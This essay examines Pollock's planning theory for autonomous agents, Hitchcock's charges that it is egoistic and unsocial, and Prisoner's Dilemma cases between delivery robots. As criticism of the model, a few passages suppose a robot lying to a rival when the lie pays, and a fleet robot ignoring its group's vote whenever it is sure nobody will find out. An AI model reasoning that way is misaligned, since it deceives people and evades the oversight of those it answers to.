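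An agent can also rank situations without storing the ranking. The rule "prefer the safer battery, and if they are equally safe, prefer more samples" ranks a vast number of situations, and Pollock's argument from memory doesn't rule it out. But a rover with that rule would never accept any extra risk to its battery, however many samples it could gain, so it would hardly leave its landing site. To make sensible trade-offs under uncertainty, it needs to know how much battery safety and samples are each worth.

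### Where the numbers come from

The designer can enter the values by hand for a simple robot in a narrow environment. Pollock thinks this will fail for an agent that must cope with an unfamiliar world, because it will need to value things it does not yet have concepts for. His extreme example is democracy. The agent must learn such values from its situation-likings, by estimating how much liking a feature tends to cause and for how long. A feature that raises the rover's liking by 4 for one hour contributes as much as one that raises it by 2 for two hours.

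The designer can still build in responses to simple things, such as heat, tilt and low charge. For example, a field mouse may have an innate fear of a hawk-shaped shadow, though probably not of hawks themselves. Conditioning then attaches likings to more complex things. Pollock calls these tools crude and leaves open how a designer could use them to produce an agent that meets specific objectives. So although the designer chooses the rover's first likings, what it later values depends on what happens to it.

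### Criticising desires

Hitchcock ranks Pollock's model above the belief-desire and BDI models, and he considers an agent's ability to criticise its own desires one of the model's great strengths. If an addict has no false beliefs about a drug and takes effective means to get it, Hume has no grounds for calling the craving unreasonable. Pollock can criticise it because satisfying it will lead to situations the addict likes less. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent drops an intention when it loses the corresponding goal, but their logic has no test for whether the goal was good.

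A defender of the belief-desire model could reply that the addict also wants to be healthy, and that this desire counts against the craving. The reluctant traveller is a harder case, since she may have no desire that conflicts with travelling. Her dislike of the trips is what counts against her desire to travel. The defender could add a general desire to enjoy life and say that she falsely believes travel will satisfy it, so that Hume's test applies to her case again. But that general desire would play much the same role as situation-liking. For someone building an agent, Pollock's version has the advantage of specifying a signal from which the agent can learn that its goals are bad.

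Hitchcock supports the model with argument rather than a comparison of working agents. In *OSCAR*, Pollock calls the architecture fully implemented, but in another abstract he says that work on its decision-theoretic planning, the part that would weigh values and probabilities, was still under way.

Pollock's criticism of desires also has a limit. He can fault the man in Hume's example, who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, provided the man would dislike the result. If the man has all the facts right and would like the ruined world more, Pollock's theory gives no more grounds for criticizing him than for criticizing Hitchcock's indifferent parent.

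## How Pollock's agent chooses its plans

The rover's likings give it values for outcomes, but it still has to decide what to do. In Pollock's later theory, locally global planning, an agent considers whether a change would improve the whole of what it already plans to do. His 1995 account had the agent compare a plan with its rivals instead. Pollock thinks the simplest method, choosing the available action with the highest expected value as the delivery robot did with the park and the road, is wrong for most agents. He thinks comparing whole plans by expected value is wrong too.

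### Why an agent should not choose acts one at a time

Pollock imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit in the truck together, but their combined weight might damage its springs. He gives no figures, so suppose that delivering each load is worth 100, each trip costs 10, and a joint trip has a 0.3 chance of causing 100 in damage.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
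|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Silver only | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Both on one trip | 200 − 10 − 0.3 × 100 | 160 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 200 − 20 | 180 |

An agent that compares single acts will choose the joint trip, because 160 is more than 90. If it has time for two trips, it should carry the loads separately, but it won't consider this option because two trips aren't a single act. With these payoffs, the agent will make this mistake whenever the chance of damage is between 0.1 and 1.

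The 180 is the value of a plan to fetch the gold and then go back for the silver, because the agent can count on going back only if it already plans to. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, defines an action's expected value as the value of performing it and none of the alternatives, so a defender of the single-act method can't credit the 180 to the gold trip alone.

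Acts can also interfere with each other. Pollock describes a delivery vehicle with a low battery that has to decide whether to recharge before or after delivering a package, and which station to use. Taken separately, the best choices might be to recharge first and to use the cheapest station. But if that station is across town, where other errands would keep the vehicle busy all afternoon, the package will be late. The vehicle should either deliver first or pay more to recharge nearby. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans, and that an act is often rational only because it belongs to a good plan.

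### Why there is no best plan

The agent could then calculate the expected value of every plan and adopt the best. But it only has to choose between plans that compete, since it can adopt both if they don't. Pollock says that two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes it impossible to carry out the other, and weakly if merging them would produce a plan worth less than at least one of them alone. For example, if an office robot has to take a copy of a document to either of two offices, its plans to visit each one compete weakly, because it could visit both but the second visit would be wasted effort.

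Suppose the delivery is worth 10, and reaching office 1 costs 2 while reaching office 2 costs 3. The plan for office 1 is worth 8 and the plan for office 2 is worth 7, so the robot should apparently go to office 1. Adding an unrelated errand worth 5, recharging the battery, to the plan for office 2 raises that plan's value to 12. The longer plan still competes with the plan for office 1, because visiting both offices and recharging would be worth only 10.

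If the robot may adopt a plan only when no competitor is worth more, it can no longer adopt the plan for office 1. It can't adopt the longer plan either, because going to office 1 and recharging is worth 13. Adding another errand to the office 2 plan could make that plan worth more than 13. As long as there are useful errands to add, the robot will have no plan it can rationally adopt.

A rule against combining unrelated errands would exclude the added errand, but it would also exclude the best plan for the truck and bring back the joint trip. The designer could instead fix a list of errands and have the robot find the best plan for the whole list. Pollock accepts that this may work for a narrow job such as delivering mail. But for a planetary rover, any manageable list will leave something out, and the best plan for a longer list may not contain the best plan for the shorter one.

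More errands can be added to a plan until it covers everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence. Pollock calls this a universal plan. Leonard Savage considered making such plans the objects of rational choice, but rejected the idea because the world is too complex. A rover that distinguished only 300 two-valued properties, such as whether the ground is loose, would have to plan for about 10⁹⁰ (2³⁰⁰) situations. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. General rules, such as "recharge when the battery is low", can cover many situations at once, but he finds it preposterous to expect them to cover everything a rover might meet.

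An agent can sometimes find an excellent plan while ignoring most of the possible situations. Pollock's example is a table with 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The agent earns $100 for each block removed. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. The agent has 300 turns to push a button. Between turns, it can pay $1 to see which blocks are still there.

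The first push of a button has a 0.55 chance of removing the block, so it is worth $53 on average. If the block is still there, it must be greasy, so a second push is worth only $8. The agent should therefore push every button once without looking, for an expected total of $15,900. Pollock reports that everyone he gave the problem to found this plan quickly, while none of the decision-theoretic planners he had surveyed a few years earlier could solve it. A planner that represented every combination of which blocks are present and which are greasy would have to handle about 10¹⁸⁰ states.

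### The master plan

A limited agent therefore makes local plans, which are small plans for particular goals. The agent can't judge a new plan by that plan's expected value alone. Recharging the battery may be a good plan in general, but not if the agent is about to replace the battery. A new plan may also make an old one unworkable, and the new plan's expected value doesn't include this loss.

Pollock's solution is to evaluate all the agent's plans together. The master plan merges every plan the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. It is much smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the circumstances that the local plans mention. Thirty plans of ten steps each produce a master plan with 300 instructions. If each instruction has its own independent condition, a universal plan for the same conditions would need 2³⁰⁰ instructions. The expected value of a master plan is how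 much better the agent expects the world to be, by its own likings, if it adopts that plan.

The marginal expected value of a change is the difference it makes to this total:

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

Here M is the current master plan, C is a change to it, and MΔC is the master plan after the change. The agent should adopt C if and only if MEV(C, M) is positive. C may add plans, delete plans or do both. For example, a robot truck that discovers a cheaper petrol station should add a plan to use it and, in the same change, delete its plan to use the old one, because it can fill its tank only once.

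Suppose the agent with the gold and silver has already adopted the joint trip, so EV(M) is 160.

| Change | New value | MEV |
|---|---|---|
| Add a separate trip for the gold, keeping the joint trip | 150 | −10 |
| Replace the joint trip with a trip for the gold | 90 | −70 |
| Replace the joint trip with one trip for each load | 180 | +20 |

Only the last change is an improvement. It deletes one plan and adds two. An agent that judged these steps separately would reject the change, because whichever step came first would lower the total. The rule lets the agent recognise the improvement once it has thought of the change, but doesn't help it think of the change. Pollock acknowledges that a complete theory would also have to explain how the agent selects changes to consider.

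### Improving the plan without end

Pollock turns the rule into a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose a possible change.
3. Try to calculate its marginal expected value.
4. If the value is positive, make the change.
5. Go back to step 2.

The truck's agent might first think of carrying the gold, which raises the value of its master plan from 0 to 90. If it then thinks of a separate trip for the silver, the value rises to 180. If it instead thinks of putting the silver in with the gold, the value rises to 160, and the agent may or may not think of separate trips later. If it has to leave before thinking of them, it should make the joint trip, because that is the best plan it has found so far.

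The loop has no final step because the agent can never finish its relevant reasoning. Pollock argues that an agent in the real world knows so little that it must rely on conclusions its evidence only makes probable. Further reasoning can always reveal an objection to one of these conclusions, and a plan that depended on that conclusion may then have to change. New information also keeps arriving. For example, someone who agrees to collect a friend from the airport "sometime Thursday afternoon" has adopted a plan without an exact time, and can't add one if the friend hasn't bought a ticket yet.

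Acting on a good plan without searching for the best resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for setting a threshold and accepting an option that reaches it. Pollock points out a difference. With a threshold of 150, a satisficer accepts the joint trip and stays with it even after thinking of two trips. With a threshold of 170, it refuses the joint trip even when it has no other plan and the truck has to leave. Pollock's agent accepts the joint trip because it is better than nothing, and switches to two trips if it finds them in time. (A satisficer that adjusted its threshold as it went along would behave more like Pollock's agent.)

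Pollock's agent also gives up its plans more readily than Bratman's. IRMA's filter usually blocks an option that conflicts with an existing plan before the agent has compared their values. Under Pollock's rule, an agent that calculates a gain of 1 from a change should make it, even if this means deleting a plan it has held for weeks. This is sensible if the calculation is right, but an agent whose estimates often vary by more than 1 might keep switching between two plans and finish neither, much as some language-model agents backtracked when they replanned at every step. The rule also doesn't specify how long the agent should keep looking for improvements.

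### Four assumptions that limit the work

If every small change meant building a new master plan, Pollock would have to replan his entire life in order to make a sandwich. He avoids this with four assumptions. The agent makes them by default and gives them up in cases where it has evidence against them:

1. Rough local plans will normally have positive expected values.
2. The expected value of two merged plans will ordinarily be the sum of their separate expected values.
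3. The agent can discover, with a feasible amount of reasoning, when that sum is wrong.
4. The agent can often repair the plans in those cases without starting again.

The agent finds promising rough plans by working backwards from its goals, as Aristotle's doctor does. It can also plan for goals it doesn't have yet. For example, someone walking through tiger country takes a gun before seeing a tiger. Pollock multiplies the value such a goal would have if the danger arose by the chance that it will arise. If escaping from a tiger is worth 1,000 and the chance of meeting one is 0.02, the goal counts for 20. If the burden of carrying a gun counts for 5, the gun is worth taking if it would save the walker in more than a quarter of tiger encounters.

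Adding up the plans' values saves the most work, because the agent can evaluate a new plan by itself and assume that the plan will add that value to its master plan. This default extends the one for adding up the values of features, and Pollock applies a similar default to probabilities. He argues that decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible if values changed with context too often, but again this doesn't show that such changes are rare. If the truck's agent adds a gold trip to the joint trip, the default adds their separate values, 90 and 160, to get 250, but the merged plan is worth only 150.

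The agent looks for such failures by searching its master plan for anything that would change the new plan's probabilities or values. Pollock thinks it is clear that a programmer could write algorithms for this search, but he leaves open whether they would be efficient. Checking the plans in pairs would not always be enough. If three errands each use 40% of a battery, the agent can do any two but not all three. Thirty plans form about a billion groups, too many to check one by one. The agent can add up the demands on a battery, but other conflicts may not be so easy to calculate.

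When the agent finds a conflict, it may be able to reorder the steps or add one, such as recharging between errands. If no repair works, it has to give up one of the plans.

### When the agent may be unable to act

The expected-value formula assumes that an agent can always do what it chooses, which Pollock calls action omnipotence. The bus strike shows that this assumption can be false, since it might keep Pollock from the cinema even if he chooses to go.

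Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is now paralysed. The formula favours the right finger, however unlikely it is to recover. If you instead evaluate trying to wiggle the finger, the right one is worth $100 multiplied by the chance that you will be able to move it, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 0.1.

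Sometimes, though, an agent can't even try. If someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. You can't try because you believe the block is gone, so you would be equally unable to try if the burning had been a trick. Some time always passes between deciding and acting, so an agent can't be certain what it will be able to try when the time comes.

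Pollock considers evaluating the decision to act, but a decision can have irrelevant effects of its own. For example, his decision to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even if she would be excited once he was running.

His answer is to evaluate a conditional policy: try to do A if you can try to do A. He calls the resulting measure the expected utility of A:

EU(A) = prob(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil given can try A)]

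Here "nil" means doing none of the alternatives. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring another $10, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly bring another $1. Multiplying each action's total payoff by the chance of being able to try it gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B. Pollock's formula applies the chance only to the extra money, so A is worth $5 and B $1.

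The agent has to calculate the value of doing nothing on the assumption that it can try A, because being able to try A may be a sign of good fortune. For example, you can rotate a $20 note in your hand only if you have one, but rotating it doesn't make you any richer.

Pollock applies the same correction to plans. Suppose the agent is certain to have the truck for one trip but has only a chance q of still having it for a second. Making two trips is then worth 90 + 90q, which exceeds the 160 for the joint trip only if q is above about 0.78. The joint trip is therefore the better plan after all if the risk of losing the truck is more than about 22%.

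Pollock also changes the probabilities in the formula. He illustrates the change with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene causes both a desire to smoke and a tendency to get cancer. Suppose half the population has the gene, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Carriers have a 0.4 chance of cancer, and nobody else gets it. Cancer has a value of −100, and the pleasure of smoking has a value of 5.

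| Probabilities used | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional probabilities | 5 − 32 = −27 | −8 |
| Causal probabilities | 5 − 20 = −15 | −20 |

The ordinary calculation favours not smoking, even though giving up the pleasure would not remove the gene. Pollock's causal probabilities keep the chance of having the gene at 0.5 whatever the person chooses, so the person should smoke for the pleasure. This makes Pollock's theory a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause and ignores what it would merely indicate.

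### Whether a limited agent could follow the method

The philosopher Adam Morton objected that allowing for an agent's limits gives the agent more to work out. An ideal agent needs only the standard formula, whereas Pollock's agent also has to estimate what it will be able to try and which of its plans are compatible. Morton grants that Pollock argues at each stage that the extra computation is manageable. But Pollock treats memory and computing power as the scarce resources and assumes the agent will follow the procedure correctly. People make mistakes, and a procedure that saves memory may also be harder to carry out correctly. This matters less for a conventional program than for a person, but a language model that worked through the calculation in words could make mistakes too.

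Morton also questioned how the method divides the agent's effort. The agent calculates carefully for small plans but examines its overall direction much more loosely. It might plan each part of a journey superbly and still be heading for disaster. Even if every procedure is as efficient as possible, the combination may not be. Similarly, the truck's agent can get stuck at 160 if it accepts an improvement at every step but considers only one plan at a time. Morton allowed that any compromise will have such failures and doubted that any single compromise is best, but he wanted a reason to think that Pollock's would fail less often than others.

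Pollock implemented only parts of the system, though a full working planner might have supplied some evidence. *The logical foundations of goal-regression planning in autonomous agents* (Pollock, 1998) presents a planner that works backwards from goals and can withdraw a plan when its parts interfere. The paper also discusses an implementation in OSCAR, but that planner did not weigh values against probabilities. Pollock also reports that OSCAR could reason about causes and probabilities in real time with about 100,000 beliefs in its database.

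Locally global planning remained a design. The project that funded the work aimed to develop a decision-theoretic planner within OSCAR, according to Grantome, a website that reproduces grant abstracts. But when Pollock set out the theory, he wrote that he was not yet ready to implement it, because building too early would obscure problems he still had to solve. So he had no trials with which to answer Morton, and supported the rule with arguments and small examples such as the truck.

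## What the individualist models leave out

Other people often appear in Pollock's examples. A wife gets angry about a run for Congress, and a friend needs collecting from the airport. To explain why good goals can have bad plans, Pollock imagines a playful friend who offers the agent ice cream if it will eat a dill pickle first. The agent works out what this new plan is worth, much as it would if no other person were involved. Hitchcock thinks a good practical reasoner has to deal with others in ways this model does not allow for.

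### Three charges

Hitchcock calls the model solipsistic because it makes no provision for verbal input from other autonomous rational agents, verbal output to them, or discussion with them. He noted in 1999 that even Pollock's "arguments" are one agent's steps from its reasons to a conclusion, with no audience and no one to reply.

The model is egoistic because the whole system works to make the world more to the agent's liking. Whether others like the result matters only if the agent cares about them, or if their reactions help or hinder something else it likes.

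The individualist models are unsocial because their agent cannot belong to a group that has procedures for deciding what the group will do, such as a country, a company's shareholders, an immediate family or a bridge group.

Hitchcock tests Pollock's theory for egoism with the example of a parent who does not care whether a baby is healthy or sick. Under the theory, this parent can still have a reason to act. Suppose stopping the baby's crying is worth 5 to the parent, medicine costs 2 and earplugs cost 1, and either would end the disturbance. Medicine leaves the parent 3 better off and earplugs 4, so under Pollock's theory the parent should buy earplugs. If the parent has the facts right, the theory gives no basis for calling this a mistake. Hitchcock concludes that Pollock's rational agent is, morally speaking, "a monster".

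An agent can escape one of the charges and still be open to the other two:

| Agent | Talks with others | Counts their likings directly | Belongs to a group that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales agent that argues with customers, and changes its mind when they argue better, but wants only its commission | Yes | No | No |
| A heating controller that works out from open windows how warm each resident likes to be, and gives them all equal weight | No | Yes | No |
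| A window-cleaning robot whose team starts on whichever side of the building most of its members turn to face, and which turns to the side that suits itself | No | No | Yes |

The cleaning robot is the least convincing of these examples, because turning to face a wall is close to speaking. Most groups decide by talking, and the easiest way to find out what people like is to ask them. This may be why Hitchcock calls the three lacks "obviously interconnected". But the sales agent shows that adding speech does not automatically supply the others.

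In his summary, Hitchcock says that the model does not allow for communication, social cooperation or moral constraints. The last two are not quite the charges he made earlier. Two strangers can cooperate to lift a pram up some steps without forming a group that has a decision procedure. And an agent that gave everyone's likings equal weight might still break a promise whenever breaking it pleased people on balance. So a designer could meet the earlier charges and still have moral constraints to add.

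### Whether the later work changes the verdict

Hitchcock was criticizing Pollock's 1995 model. He added that Pollock's newer theory, then in manuscript, appeared to have the same strengths and weaknesses, but he had not evaluated it. Pollock later published that theory in *Thinking about Acting*. According to its abstract, the book is divided into parts on values, probabilities and their use in decisions. No heading in the table of contents on Pollock's website refers to communication, other agents or morality.

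A passing remark might not show up in the headings. But Hitchcock was asking for new components, and the later theory's central rule still measures every change to the master plan by the agent's own likings. Pollock describes his account of values as "somewhat reminiscent of Bentham". Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, added up the pleasures and pains of everyone an action affects, while Pollock's agent adds up only its own likings, which falls short of what Hitchcock wanted.

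In 2017 Hitchcock reprinted his paper with all three charges still in the abstract. In *Postscript*, a new chapter for the same volume, he again found the model deficient on communication, cooperation and moral constraints (Hitchcock 2017). The chapter does not cite *Thinking about Acting*, so he was repeating his verdict on the earlier model. Still, the outline of the later theory gives no reason to withdraw that verdict.

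### A parallel diagnosis of BDI models

A year before Hitchcock's paper, Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, had also called existing BDI models solipsistic, because these models concentrate on one agent's decisions and have no explicit structures for social activity. They blamed the usual assumption that all of an agent's attitudes are internally motivated, meaning that the agent would form them even without social influence. Socially motivated attitudes are those an agent adopts or keeps because it is in a system with other agents.

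Other researchers had already proposed adding commitments that one agent has to another. Panzarasa and colleagues thought this covered too little, and gave three kinds of case that it misses:

- One agent may persuade another to adopt a belief or goal without any earlier commitment between them.
- An agent may acquire goals from a role. A secretary can take on the goal of doing what the boss requires while the boss's post is still vacant.
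- An agent may pick up a goal from someone who doesn't know of its existence, outside any role or relationship.

BDI models don't specify where attitudes come from, so a designer can include a goal that came from a boss. But a model with no record of the goal's source can't represent why the secretary should drop it on leaving the job.

Panzarasa and colleagues use "solipsistic" more broadly than Hitchcock does. Their complaint concerns where an agent's attitudes come from, while his charge of egoism concerns whose likings the agent's choices must take into account. For example, someone persuaded by an advertiser to want a new phone has a socially motivated desire but may still care about nobody else.

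### Speech as one more action

An individualist can reply that Pollock's model doesn't need a special component for speech, any more than it needs one for cycling. Speaking is an action and listening is a kind of perception, so a general planner can handle both.

This works well for asking questions. The delivery robot's park route was worth 6.4 and its road route 5.8. Suppose the park gate is open with probability 0.6, and the park route is worth 10 if the gate is open and 1 if it is locked. A robot that can first call the park keeper will use the park when the gate is open and the road when it isn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 8.32. That is 1.92 more than the park route is worth without the call, so the call is worth making if its drawbacks amount to less than 1.92.

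Pollock's theory of belief can also use the keeper's answer. As Hitchcock explains it, a person's assertion can be evidence for what they assert, and two people's word is usually better evidence than one's. (It would be worse evidence in a community where people confirmed each other's statements only when they were making things up.) Pollock also planned to use OSCAR to study reasoning about other rational agents. If the first charge means that his agent could never learn from what others tell it, the charge is too strong.

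Pollock's agent could even learn from criticism. Pollock distinguishes a reason against a conclusion from a reason to doubt the step that led to it. If an object looks red, you have a reason to think it is red, but that reason loses force if you learn that a red light is shining on the object. If someone else pointed out the light, the agent would revise its belief. But it would have no reason to explain its own conclusion or answer an objection unless doing so happened to be its best plan.

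The reply also doesn't distinguish telling the truth from telling a useful lie. If the robot could save 0.5 by telling a rival that an open gate is locked, and the lie had no downside, the reply implies that it should lie. The designer can make the robot dislike lying, but then the first reply depends on a second one, that the agent's likes and dislikes can supply whatever the model seems to lack.

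### Likings that include other people's welfare

Hitchcock accepts that, on an individualist model, a parent who likes the baby to be healthy will buy the medicine. Pollock can also explain why parents should care about this, because he takes the design problem for human beings to include perpetuating the species, and a species of indifferent parents would not last long. But this explanation only criticizes the design of an indifferent parent, and gives that parent no reason to start caring.

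Pollock's test for desires, which counted against the woman who kept travelling abroad without enjoying it, can also count against concern for others. Suppose a tired parent wants the baby to get well and gets up every night to look after it, but does not like life any better when the baby is well. By Pollock's test this desire is a mistake, and a fully rational parent would lose it. Hitchcock objected that the theory gives no grounds for criticising indifference. He doesn't draw this further consequence, but it strengthens his objection, because it implies that the parent should become indifferent.

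The theory gives the wrong answer for the tired parent, whose care for the baby does not depend on enjoying the result. A defender could reply that such parents are rare, and no doubt they are, because people who want their children to be well are usually happier when their children are well. But the theory gives the right answer for those happier parents because they already like the right things.

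### Membership as a set of conditional plans

Pollock's agents can adopt conditional plans, so one could plan to play bridge on Tuesdays if three others turn up, or to vote its shares each spring and sell them if the dividend falls. It would then do much of what a member of a bridge group or a shareholder does. Hitchcock's claim that the agent cannot belong to a group seems too strong if belonging means only behaving like a member.

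The difficulty comes when the group decides against the agent's wishes. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots votes to keep out of the park. For our robot, taking the road instead of the park means giving up 0.6. If the fleet catches half of all offenders and fines them 1, the expected fine is 0.5 and the robot should use the park. If the fine is 2, the expected fine is 1 and the robot should obey. In both cases, the robot uses the vote only to predict what the others will do to it and gives no weight to the vote itself.

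An individualist can add the long-term benefits of being a trusted member, which will often exceed 0.6. The robot will then usually obey, but by this reasoning it should still disobey whenever it is sure that nobody will find out, as some human members do. If the other members object that the group had decided, then on the conditional-plan account the offender has no reason to change unless the objection also changes the payoffs.

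Conditional plans also give an agent more guidance on responding to a decision than on helping to make one. A company director deciding how to vote should ask what would be good for the company, whereas Pollock's agent would ask which vote would lead to a situation it likes better, and these questions can have different answers.

### Whether shared goals would be enough

The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid would keep the means-end reasoning but change whose goals it serves. According to Gloor (2014), in *Collective Intentionality and Practical Reason*, Schmid thinks the fault lies in individualism about goals, the assumption that only an agent's own desires can move it to act. In his view, people can share a goal and be moved by it directly. They can then rely on each other's help without using each other as mere tools, just as people don't use themselves as tools when they pursue their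 own goals. If Schmid is right, a designer could keep much of Pollock's planner and let it plan for shared goals as well as its own.

Gloor rejects this diagnosis. She considers a group whose members calculate that they no longer need someone's contribution and exclude that person. Suppose the four members of a courier cooperative share the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible. One of them delivers 5 parcels an hour but gets in the way of the other three, so they deliver 6 fewer between them. Excluding that member would raise the total by 1 parcel an hour, so means-end reasoning from the shared goal favours it. Gloor thinks shared goals merely move the egoism from the individual to the group. In her view, the excluded member has a claim against such treatment, and would have one even without sharing a goal with the others.

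Schmid could answer that the members of a decent cooperative also share the goal of looking after one another, which would count against the exclusion. But the courier's claim would then last only as long as the group had that goal. The group here plays the same role as the parent in the case of the indifferent parent.

Gloor also argues that purely instrumental reasoning gives too little guidance, because it requires an agent either to take the means to its goal or to give the goal up, without settling which. Adding that we should pursue prudent goals goes beyond instrumental reasoning, since it is a claim about which goals are worth having. Pollock's model also goes beyond it, because his agent drops goals that lead to situations it would like less. But the model remains egoistic, because the standard it adds is the agent's own liking. This supports Gloor's view that the source of the standard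 matters. She concludes that human agency makes no sense unless moral responsibility comes before instrumental rationality. That conclusion is much more ambitious, and one can accept the courier's claim without it.

### Rationality and morality

An individualist could agree that the indifferent parent and the cooperative behave badly, but deny that this is a problem for a theory of rationality. We don't call a chess program irrational for lacking kindness. Some of Pollock's statements support this reply. In his work on evaluation, he defines value as whatever an agent's comparisons of plans and goals measure, and sets aside how this relates to value in other parts of philosophy. Elsewhere he says that a theory of rationality describes how a cognitive architecture works, and that rationality seems to make demands on us because we tend to want to correct our violations of it when we notice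 them.

The reply would succeed if Hitchcock's only complaint were that a rational agent can't be a monster. But he was asking for a comprehensive theory of *good* practical reasoning, which he takes to include some morality. In *Postscript* he says that means-end reasoning involves finding a means that would achieve the goal and checking that it is permissible.

The reply also doesn't answer the other two charges, because being unable to discuss a plan or serve on a committee is not a moral failing. If Pollock's theory describes how people reason, it should presumably cover the reasoning they do together. Pollock could say that his theory describes the machinery of a single mind, and that conversations and committees are among the things this machinery deals with. That division of labour is defensible, but it means that an engineer who builds the machinery still has to decide what will make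 the agent honest, considerate or loyal to a group's decisions.

Separating rationality from morality also obscures how an agent can harm itself by disregarding others. In a social dilemma, each agent chooses well by its own preferences, but all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached by cooperating.

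## How individually rational choices can harm everyone, and repairs that keep the individual standpoint

Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms share a path that snow blocks every morning. Each robot can help clear the snow or leave the job to the other, and must choose before seeing what the other does. The table shows each robot's payoff for the morning, with the first robot's listed first.

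| | Second robot clears | Second robot leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First robot leaves it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Clearing the snow counts as cooperating and leaving it counts as defecting.

Under Pollock's rule, an agent should make any change that has a positive marginal expected value. If the first robot plans to clear the snow, dropping that plan raises its payoff by 5 − 3 = 2 if the second robot clears, and by 1 − 0 = 1 if the second doesn't. If the first robot thinks the second will clear with probability p, its expected gain is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is always positive, so it leaves the snow. The second robot reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cleared.

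The same result holds for any payoffs in the same order, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation.

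### Ten robots and one charger

In a larger group, each agent may do so little harm that its own share of the damage gives it little reason to hold back. Suppose ten robots share a charging station, and each can draw extra power at night. An extra draw is worth 1 to the robot that takes it, but it wears down the station, so each of the ten robots loses 0.3. A robot gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by drawing, however many others draw. If all ten draw, each gains 1 and loses 3, so each is 2 worse off than if none had.

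| Robots that draw | Result for each that draws | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

When four or more robots draw, even those that draw are worse off than if none had. A robot that stops alone does worse, because it gives up 1 to save itself 0.3. If four robots stopped together, each would give up 1 and save 1.2, whatever the other six did. But any one of the four would do better still if it kept drawing while the other three stopped.

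A Pollock-style robot counts the 0.3 that it loses through its own draw. It has no reason to count the 2.7 that the other nine together lose through that draw unless it likes their being well charged.

### What the argument assumes

The payoffs are meant to include everything the robots care about. If the first robot disliked leaving the second alone in the snow enough to outweigh a gain of 2, the table would have different payoffs and the robots would be playing a different game. The robots need not be selfish for the argument to hold. Even if they were carrying medicine to two different hospitals, each devoted to the patients at its own, the same payoffs would lead both to defect.

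It also assumes that the robots meet only once, that nobody will enforce an agreement between them, and that neither robot's choice influences the other's. Some philosophers have found the last assumption misleading when two agents reason alike. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two agents who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. On his argument, the two agents will make the same choice, so each should choose the option that is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

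Suppose there is a chance q that the second robot does whatever the first does. Clearing is then worth 3q to the first robot, and leaving the snow is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Clearing is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. But this calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which also led to the conclusion that the smoker should give up a harmless pleasure. Pollock's causal probabilities keep the second robot's choice fixed because the first robot doesn't cause it, so his agent would defect even against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers disagree about whether it should, but according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), they have argued mostly about exact copies and have discussed other opponents only informally.

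The argument also does not predict what people will do. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, reports that people in experiments cooperate more than strictly rational players would, and earn more as a result.

### Whether a single scale of utility can describe an agent's motives

In a panel discussion published as *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi objected to how economists and game theorists model agents. He thinks decision theory should be an "empty shell" that helps an agent choose, given its motives, without specifying what they are. On this view, utility is part of the mechanism for choosing, not something the agent wants. He says economists claim to know this but then forget it, so a designer who borrows their framework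 also accidentally adopts the assumption that agents care only about profit. An altruistic agent may be less competitive, but it is no less rational given its motives.

He also denies that goals are interchangeable. An investor can move its money to whichever activity would give the best return, but an agent with real motives starts from the goals active in its present situation and looks for ways to achieve them. *Artificial social intelligence* (Conte, 1999) makes a similar point about software assistants. An assistant can't serve its user well just by calculating the user's utility, because people reorder their preferences when they learn something new, and sometimes refuse to give up one goal for another even when the exchange would increase their utility.

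This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the snow example. The argument for defecting depends only on ranking 5 above 3 and 1 above 0, which a robot can do without treating all its goals as interchangeable. The criticism applies more to the charger example, where the gain of 0.7 comes from subtracting wear on the station from the value of extra power. A robot that couldn't compare the two couldn't calculate that gain. But a robot that refused all such comparisons would have the same trouble as the rover that never left its landing site because it would accept no extra risk to its battery.

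The complaint about profit is stronger. A designer who fills in the payoff table with each firm's earnings may find a dilemma that agents with other motives wouldn't face. This is a reason to check where the numbers come from, but two agents whose correctly measured payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 still face the dilemma.

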